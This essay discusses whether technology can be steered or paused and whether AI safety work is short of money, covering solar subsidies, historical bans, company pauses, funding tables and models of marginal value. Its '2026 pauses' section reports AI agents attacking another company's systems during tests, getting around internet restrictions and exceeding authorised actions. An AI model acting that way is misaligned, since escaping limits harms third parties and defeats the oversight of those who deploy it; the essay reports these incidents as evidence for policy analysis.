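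Good evidence shows that prices affect what engineers work on. Acemoglu and colleagues cite two studies. One found that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. The other found a similar effect in patents from 1970 to 1994. These studies support the model's starting point, but they don't establish that a temporary push is enough, which is a mathematical result of the model. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) combines several studies with rough estimates of side effects and finds suggestive evidence that markets substantially misdirect research in automation, health care and energy.

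For AI, the model suggests that how long safety work needs support depends on whether it replaces something or adds to it. A safer design that does the same jobs as a riskier one is a close substitute. Donors might need to support it only until it is about as good, after which companies would improve it for their own reasons. Testing, monitoring and security are closer to complements, because they accompany an AI system and the need for them grows as systems become more capable. They will probably need support for as long as capabilities keep advancing, either from donors or from rules that make companies pay.

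### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best-known case of people deliberately speeding up a substitute technology. According to Sandberg, its early supporters worried that fossil fuels would run out, and concern about pollution and climate change came later. For decades, solar power could not compete on price.

Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled, a pattern known as Swanson's law. After *n* doublings, therefore:

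price = starting price × 0.8^*n*

Ten doublings of total production, a roughly thousandfold increase, bring the price down to 11% of its starting level. In *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?*, Max Roser (2020) gives the inflation-adjusted price of a solar module as about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019.

On this account, the price of solar panels depends more on how many panels people have bought than on how much time has passed. The first buyers pay the most, while the savings they make possible go mainly to later buyers, so few people want to be first. Subsidies gave people a reason to buy early. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, for instance, guaranteed owners of new solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, well above the market rate, and electricity customers covered the difference. Factories produced more, panels became cheaper,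 and more people were willing to buy them with less generous subsidies.

The price curve alone can't prove that subsidies caused the fall, since lower prices also increase sales. Improvements in materials and manufacturing would have lowered the price somewhat without subsidies. But the subsidies clearly paid for panels that few people would otherwise have bought, and the industry probably learned more from making them than it would have from making far fewer. Drago uses renewable energy as his main evidence that people can steer technology. He says investors and governments sustained it until it could compete with fossil fuels.

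Solar power therefore counts against the view that the date a technology arrives is fixed. But it doesn't show that steering technology is easy, since the push took decades and large sums of public money, and it came after fossil fuels had done a great deal of damage. Sandberg mentions two faster cases, the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme to reach the Moon, each of which probably brought its goal forward by a decade or more. But he thinks they are poor models, because both were part of a national security race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Smaller sums should go further in young fields, where researchers often learn the most from the first studies.

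### Technologies that people held back

People have also slowed technologies down, with mixed results. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely at the request of the dairy industry. Most countries ban many recreational drugs, yet production and use remain widespread. By contrast, governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Treaties have not eliminated chemical weapons, but without those treaties the weapons would probably be far more common.

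Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have to cooperate. Bans also affect research and business more than they affect criminals, since most researchers and companies want to obey the law. None of the bans he considered was completely effective.

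After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned or banned cloning people, and no cloning industry appeared. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. A technology is much easier to give up when hardly anybody wants it, so this success may be less impressive than it looks.

Nuclear power is a better test because many countries had good reasons to want it. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa describes how public opposition and regulation slowed it. At first, each doubling of total capacity reduced the cost of a plant by a roughly constant fraction, as with solar panels. From about 1970, opposition and stricter rules led companies to build fewer plants and run fewer small experiments with new designs, so they learned less about building cheaply and safely, and nuclear power stayed expensive. Korzekwa says safety oversight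 has made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that, because of this restraint, the countries concerned lost between $1 billion and $10 billion and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year. Holding back a technology can be a mistake, and evidence that people can do it doesn't show when they should.

Nuclear power is one of three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for valuable technologies that someone passed up because of harm to other people. Another is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Climate scientists and campaigners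 have nevertheless prevented most experiments. Opponents say nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition to the research is one reason the evidence is lacking.

Geoengineering also shows how much influence a few people can have in a small field. For decades, climate scientists largely avoided the subject. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold. Korzekwa concludes that scientists have particular influence over a technology in its early stages. He is unsure whether a taboo could work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers in it.

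The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This can produce an answer sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. Korzekwa writes that challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until several vaccines had been approved after ordinary trials. He attributes this to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research, whose members get blamed if an approved trial hurts someone but get little credit if it saves lives. The wiki page puts the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa gives a vaguer estimate of many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars.

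### Is restraint possible only when it costs little?

Barnett and colleagues dismiss the two most famous of these cases. They argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that human cloning takes too long to bring benefits. They would rather judge humanity's self-control by nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

They are right about cloning and largely right about nuclear power. The ban on blinding lasers also fits their theory, since armies have developed lasers that dazzle people instead. Geoengineering fits less well because it has no quick substitute and would work within months or years of starting. But the worst costs of global warming are still to come, so governments have not yet given up much by waiting.

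Challenge trials are the hardest case for the theory. The benefit would have come within weeks, and ordinary trials came too late for people who died in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues deny that people can forgo such a technology, but not that people can delay it, so they could reply that the vaccines still came. A month's delay is consistent with that view, but they would also have to concede that a committee can change when a vaccine arrives, which matters enormously.

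Korzekwa makes a better reply against his own examples. The world would have gained a great deal from challenge trials, but it isn't clear how much of that gain Pfizer or Moderna could have kept. The benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, are also spread across the public. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Technologies that would have made the world much richer have stalled for years, but we have fewer examples of companies turning down technologies that would have made them much richer.

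The history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Only nine countries have them, although they offer a unique military advantage and many more countries could have afforded to build them. Sandberg attributes this to political pressure and control over materials and key components. However, if a technology threatens everybody, even one owner may be enough to cause the harm.

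AI shares some features with both the successes and the failures. Training the most capable systems takes large, expensive data centres, which makes control easier. But companies expect to keep much of the value, many countries and companies are involved, and a finished model is a file that people can copy. Korzekwa adds that from the outside, a data centre training a dangerous AI might look much like one updating a search engine. He also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

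### The pauses of 2026

AI companies delayed some of their own work in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

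A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and running them with access to tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the decision to earlier incidents, and reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

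OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

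These decisions are direct evidence against the strong form of the inevitability claim. Two of the richest companies in the field changed their dates, and one withheld a product, because of what they had learned about safety. But both were responding to embarrassing incidents that could have led to lawsuits or regulation, so they had selfish reasons to stop, and the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks.

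Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to longer pauses. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) explained in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its pauses that summer show that it was still willing to stop some work. But the new policy reflects a real problem, since a company may achieve little by stopping alone.

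### The arithmetic of pausing alone

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the lead in AI has changed hands at a median interval of about seven weeks, and that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about 17 weeks.

Suppose a company that has just taken the lead stops improving its models for 26 weeks. If the usual pattern continues, a rival will overtake it after about seven weeks, and the field will advance without it for the other 19. After about 17 weeks, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the one it stopped at. A two-week pause uses up less than a third of the typical lead, which helps explain why companies can take short pauses without losing the lead.

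More participants would make the same pause more effective:

| Who pauses for 26 weeks | Weeks until another developer matches today's best model |
|---|---|
| The leading company | about 7 |
| Every company with closed models | about 17 |
| Every developer | 26 or more |

These figures are rough. Epoch's median comes from a period in which everyone was racing, and half of all leads lasted longer. If a leader stopped, its rivals might slow down too, or they might speed up to win its customers. Developers of open models learn partly from the leading companies, so they might need more than 17 weeks to catch up if those companies stopped publishing and releasing. Still, the table shows why the effect of a pause depends on who else takes part, and why the last few developers to join are so important.

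An agreement would also make a pause less harmful to each company. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, but if they all stop together, its position relative to them stays about the same. A company could then more easily agree to a pause it would never choose by itself, as long as it can check that the others are keeping to it. Sandberg's findings suggest that an agreement would work best with one authority to enforce it. Bostrom raised the international version of the problem in 2002, when he asked how much safety countries would gain by banning a technology if less scrupulous countries kept developing it.

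Governments have taken small steps in this direction. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly urged them in June 2026 to build ways of slowing AI down. That month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a 30-day national security review for the most advanced models. If every company waited 30 days before each release, the delay wouldn't put any of them behind. But the review is voluntary, and a company that skipped it would gain about four weeks on its rivals, more than half of a typical lead.

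Some changes don't need an agreement. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues divided the world into two regions and found that regulation in the richer one alone might be enough to prevent an environmental disaster, if clean technology was a close enough substitute for dirty technology. Similarly, German customers paid for many of the early solar panels, but buyers in other countries also got the lower prices without having to sign anything. A safety method with few drawbacks could spread between AI companies in the same way, but a pause stops working once enough rivals carry on.

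## Is AI safety work short of money?

Companies pay for safety work when they expect it to earn them more than it costs. Donors matter most for the work that companies don't expect to be profitable, so we need to identify that work before funding totals are much use in judging whether AI safety is short of money.

### What companies will and won't pay for

Companies can often copy a competitor's method for making AI systems safer. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million in accidents. Together they would save $20 million, but no company will spend $10 million to save itself $4 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which asks whether insurers could make AI companies more careful, gives these shared benefits and the high upfront cost of research as reasons to expect too little safety research. Companies also share a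 reputation, so if one caused an accident as notorious as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the whole industry would suffer and that company would bear only part of the damage.

Many of the people AI could harm aren't customers of the company responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims bear harms that the maker of the image generator does not. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widely spread, appear late or are hard to trace. A catastrophe is the extreme case, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people are hurt.

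Competition gives companies a further reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each gains from being first but bears only part of the risk its speed adds. In the paper's worked example, the laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule that served their joint interests.

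The example illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast, since it simply assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. It does suggest a limit to what research money can do. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. The common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. On these assumptions, donors should care about policy work as well as research. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed.

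Companies have reasons to pay for some safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to drug makers, which compete fiercely but seldom cut corners on safety. They need regulators' approval before they can sell a drug, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. These pressures are much weaker for AI companies, partly because customers find it hard to judge whether an AI system is safe.

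Customers can judge everyday mistakes more easily. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines travel agencies that use a chatbot built on another company's language model. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The language model's supplier may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones also cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

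Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The study of insurance makes a similar distinction, since it finds far less evidence that companies neglect frequent, minor accidents. Companies therefore have good reasons to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice but weak reasons to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. This is still largely theory, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It added that concern for users' trust might make companies more careful than short-term competition suggests.

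### How much donors give

The AI safety field was tiny in 2017, with about $9 million in funding that year according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). That figure must be partly a projection, because it was published in February.

The most detailed recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a website where donors fund public project proposals, and its bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

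| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
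| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The totals are sums of the columns. They are about 63 and 206 times the 2017 figure.

Some of this money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has made a large grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now gives grants of its own. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture. A bigger problem is that many of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. In June the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological threats and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November. Longview, which advises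 rich donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's figure covers all its causes, including animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million, and Longview and Macroscopic only match their 2025 totals, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.5 billion.

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, gives more than all the others combined. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. However, the organisation's September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, counts work on biological threats separately. It reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the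 field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The organisation's own account is probably more accurate. If so, the table needs little correction here.

Researchers will spend much of the money committed in 2026 in later years. The commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

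### Comparing safety with investment in AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $390 for every dollar in the 2026 column of the table. This ratio compares two very different kinds of spending, though people often use ratios like it to show how neglected safety is.

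Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and power supplies. Some of that equipment runs ordinary online services, and some runs safety research. AI companies also employ safety researchers, but publish little about what they spend on them. If 1% of the $725 billion in capital spending supported safety research, that would be about $7 billion, or four times what donors expect to give. We don't know whether the true share is higher or lower.

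The table leaves out government funding too. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from companies and charities, for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In the United States, two government agencies are funding university research on controlling AI and understanding how it works. Manifund also leaves out $250 million worth of computing power that NVIDIA promised in October 2026 for British research on the safety and security of AI agents over five years.

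Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work and 500 did other work such as policy. A commenter objected that the count missed dozens of organisations, so the field is probably larger. Even two or three times as many people would be few for a problem of this size.

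Safety looks less neglected when measured by research papers. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify every title and abstract. The count may include papers only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, covered a much wider collection of articles through 2023. It also found rapid growth, but safety was still a very small part of AI research.

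AI safety gets between a fraction of 1% and about 8% of the attention that AI gets, depending on the measure. Donors can't tell from these shares what more money would do.

### What one more dollar is worth

The idea behind neglectedness is that an extra dollar does less as a field gets more money. A common way to model this is to assume that value grows with the logarithm of funding. Let *F* be total funding and *V* the value it produces:

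*V* = *a* × ln *F*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* stands for how much is at stake and how much research can help. Every doubling of funding then adds the same amount of value. Going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, although the second step costs a hundred times more. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

d*V*/d*F* = *a* / *F*

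If *a* stays the same, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. Funding grew about 206-fold between 2017 and 2026, so an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 1/206 as much as one did in 2017.

Returns may diminish more slowly than this. In Gan's model, half of safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share that goes to safety. If all the value of safety funding grew with its square root, an extra dollar would lose value only in proportion to the square root of the total:

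| Year | Total funding | Value of an extra dollar, logarithm (2017 = 100) | Value of an extra dollar, square root (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | $566 million | 1.6 | 13 |
| 2026 | $1,850 million | 0.5 | 7 |

The two assumptions differ by a factor of 14 for 2026. Both are convenient guesses about the shape of the curve, not based on measurements of what safety funding has achieved. *F* should also include what companies and governments spend on the same kind of work. If they spend as much as donors do in 2026, then under the logarithmic model an extra dollar that year is worth half as much.

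The calculation so far holds *a* constant, but AI has changed since 2017. Researchers can now test their ideas on powerful systems that didn't exist then, and many people think the danger is greater. To cancel out the growth in funding since then, *a* would have to be 206 times as large. A higher estimate of the danger could hardly achieve this alone, because even a rise from 1% to 100% is only a hundredfold. But it could cancel out the growth over the last year, when funding roughly tripled. For someone whose estimate of the risk went from 3% to 10% in that time, an extra dollar is worth about as much as it was in 2025.

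Urgency also affects how much an extra dollar is worth. Suppose the benefit depends on the total funding safety work receives before AI reaches some dangerous level, and that funding stays at $1.85 billion a year. The total will be about $56 billion if that level is 30 years away, but under $6 billion if it is three years away. In the logarithmic model, an extra dollar is ten times as valuable in the three-year case because the total is a tenth as large.

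It might seem that faster spending on capabilities should also make each safety dollar more valuable. In this model it doesn't. Suppose that safety depends on the ratio of safety funding to capabilities funding, *C*. Then:

*V* = *a* × ln(*F*/*C*) = *a* × ln *F* − *a* × ln *C*

More money for capabilities makes the world less safe, but the safety gained per extra dollar of safety funding, *F*, is still *a*/*F*. So the $390 to $1 ratio, even if accurate, would not by itself show that an extra dollar for safety does a lot of good. Spending on capabilities raises the value of that dollar only if it raises the stakes, brings the danger closer or makes safety research more productive.

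### Are people scarcer than money?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued that money was no longer the main constraint. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but very few people could find and vet projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving made one fewer hire, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

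The post was a job advertisement, so some caution is warranted. A commenter also asked how grantmakers could be so scarce when several well-known groups still wanted money. He named five, including Apollo Research and METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and thought each could use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives out millions of dollars by having people assess applications part-time for a month or two.

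Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still be short of money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for somebody to review its application. The extra work may also be worthwhile, but less so than Coefficient Giving's other options. He added that much of the new staff's time would go to planning and to finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

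The first three reasons leave room for other donors, because the organisation could use the money now and Coefficient Giving isn't supplying it. A donor should still ask whether Coefficient Giving would have paid a few months later, in which case the donation would displace its money. The last reason suggests that the work may not be worth its price.

Since May, grantmakers' time has become less of a limit, or at least they have worked around it. Coefficient Giving now usually requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a grant. It committed $352 million in August, and approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Larger grants also move more money for each hour of staff time. But in September, Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main obstacle to doing more, and said the field had more promising projects than people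 to work on them.

Small projects have a harder time getting funded, and the evidence of a shortage of money is clearest there, although the sums are tiny compared with a billion dollars. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give in a round that closed in July 2026, and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000. If those 33 were all among the endorsed ones, funding the other 58 would have taken about $1.8 million more. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new groups, went from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact has partly filled the gap, with more than 1,200 grants totalling about $9 million.

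If donors' 2026 total were split evenly among the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount, each would get about $1.7 million. The headcount is probably too low and many grants cover several years, but even a third of that amount is more than most people's work costs. Money has probably grown faster than the number of people able to use it.

Donations can pay to train more people for AI safety work. Kairos, which supports university groups and other programmes that bring people into the field, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. Higher salaries can also attract people from AI companies. But experienced researchers can supervise only a few beginners at once, and money can't replace the years beginners need to gain experience.

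Computing power may be a quicker way to turn money into research. A finding from August 2026 suggests that AI agents can do some alignment research. If so, a group with a large budget could run many agents without hiring many more people. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power for technical research. Experienced researchers, who are already scarce, are still needed to choose good questions and notice when an agent's answer is wrong. As agents get better at checking results as well as producing them, a lack of money would again become more of a limit on the field. Agents could also speed up capabilities work, so safety research might grow faster without catching up.

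### How much more money is coming?

Much more money could arrive soon from people who got rich from AI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations. Ransohoff's total for all these sources was about $370 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. Giving away 10% of that a year would mean $37 billion in annual donations.

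Everything in that calculation is uncertain. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk in July 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger called a 10% rate "not a crazy assumption" but warned that the estimate depends on the share prices of two companies. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that rich donors have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would produce about $4–6 billion a year. Reich worried in particular about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction at once but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. But he thought people who expect AI to transform the world within 10 or 20 years might spend faster than donors usually do.

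Most of this money will go to other causes, such as medicine. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) tries to estimate AI safety's share. In its main scenario, strictly defined AI safety gets $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, when the model assumes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's wealth becomes available to spend. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028 in this scenario, and its capacity doesn't catch up with the funding until 2033. Chuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast.

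The scenario's estimates for the early years already look too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the model's estimate of what the whole field can use in 2028. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Coefficient Giving probably defines safety work more broadly and some of its grants last for years. Committing the money also doesn't prove that grantees will use it well. Still, the amount of money the field can use seems to grow faster when large funders set out to increase it.

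The money from Anthropic's employees is especially hard to predict. Chuzeville assumes they have $10.9 billion to give, while the figure in Ransohoff's essay is $60 billion. How much they give to AI safety depends on when they can sell their shares, what the shares are worth by then and whether they care about AI safety more than other causes. If an extra $6.84 billion a year did reach the field on top of today's $1.85 billion, one more dollar would do about a fifth as much good as it does now, according to the logarithmic model. Donors therefore have to consider when to give as well as how much. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

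### Does the risk deserve more money?

Whether AI safety work is short of money depends partly on how serious the risk is. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues that even a small risk would justify enormous spending. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% was justified, even without counting future generations.

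One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to an interview with Jones by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) concluded from Jones's paper that safety work gets less than a thousandth of what it should. Donors supply about 1/170 of the $310 billion, on Manifund's figures for 2026, not counting money from companies and governments. The gap has narrowed but is still very large.

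However, the value of removing a danger puts only an upper limit on what to spend. If nobody knows how to reduce the danger, the best amount is zero. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1:

effectiveness of spending × years × value of avoiding the risk

If the effectiveness is one half, the period is ten years and the value is 60% of a year's GDP, their product is 3, so society should spend. If either the risk or the effectiveness is five times smaller, the product is 0.6, and society should spend nothing. The case for spending hundreds of billions therefore depends on assumptions that a reasonable person could reject.

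In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans is sceptical of both Jones's figure and the story behind it, in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone to protect its own existence. Someone who agrees with him could think, without contradiction, that AI safety already gets too much money. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that companies can lose control of their systems on a small scale, but not how likely a loss of control is to become a catastrophe.

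In the logarithmic model, a donor who thinks the risk is a hundredth as large should value an extra dollar a hundredth as much. The growth in donations between 2025 and 2026 reduced the value of an extra dollar by a factor of only about three. So when someone is deciding whether to give to AI safety at all, their view of the risk and of whether research can reduce it should matter much more than the recent growth in funding.

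## What happens when a field gets extra money?

The logarithmic model of funding assumes that a gift of one dollar raises the total by one dollar. Displacement can make the real increase smaller, because another funder might have paid for the same project. A donor can estimate the loss from *q*, the probability that another funder would have paid for the project, and *r*, the value of what that funder does with the money instead, as a fraction of the project's value.

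With probability 1 − *q*, nobody else would have paid, and the gift achieves its full face value. With probability *q*, the project would have gone ahead anyway, so all the gift adds is the other funder's next choice, which is worth *r*. On average, the gift achieves this share of its face value:

(1 − *q*) + *q* × *r*

Suppose there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid, and that its next choice is half as good. Then *q* is 0.8, *r* is 0.5, and the gift achieves 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of its face value. A gift of $1,000 does as much good as $600 would if displacement didn't exist. Other values give quite different answers:

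| Chance that someone else would have paid (*q*) | Their next choice is worthless (*r* = 0) | Half as good (*r* = 0.5) | Nearly as good (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column shows that *q*, which donors tend to worry about, hardly matters if the other funder has something nearly as good to fund. The value of *r* falls when a field runs short of good projects, which is one way diminishing returns affect a donor. It also falls if the other funder would spend the money on a cause the donor cares less about. It can rise above 1 if the other funder chooses better than the donor, and it is negative if that funder would pay for something harmful.

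The formula can also change which project a donor should pick. Suppose project A has the values above, while project B is only 70% as good but has a 10% chance of finding another funder. With *r* still at 0.5, a gift to B achieves 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, compared with 0.6 for A. If a large funder has promised to top up A to a fixed budget, *q* is 1 for every dollar below that budget, and the gift mostly saves that funder money. Donors can often find out about such a promise by asking the organisation.

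### Gifts towards a threshold

As with the $100 towards hiring a researcher, a small gift towards a large sum has a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a group needs $2 million to open a laboratory, and a donor thinks other gifts will total between $1 million and $3 million, with every total equally likely. A gift of $1,000 has a one in 2,000 chance of completing the sum ($1,000 out of the $2 million range). If the laboratory is worth what it costs, the gift's expected effect is worth $1,000.

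The chance depends heavily on what the donor knows about other gifts. If the donor knows that other gifts will total between $1.9 million and $2.1 million, the chance rises to one in 200, and the expected effect is $10,000. If other gifts can't exceed $500,000, the chance is zero, and the donor should give to something else or wait for a larger donor.

So far we have assumed that other people's gifts are independent of each other, but in real campaigns people watch what others do. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, points out that if no single donor can cover the fixed cost of, say, a new building, nobody may give, because each expects the others to hold back. Fundraisers therefore collect about 30% of the goal from a few large donors before they announce the campaign, so that later donors can be fairly confident the building will go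 up. A field experiment in a university's fundraising campaign supported the theory. An early gift can therefore bring in other people's money, which economists call crowding in.

### What one grant does for a scientist

Economists estimate the size of displacement with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who only just won funding with applicants who only just lost. The two groups are almost equally good, so later differences between them come mostly from the money. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the money's effect, because funders pick the strongest applicants, who would have done well anyway.

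The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, ranks its grant applicants, so scientists just above the funding cutoff can be compared with those just below it. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that a scientist who narrowly missed out still published about 14 papers in that time.

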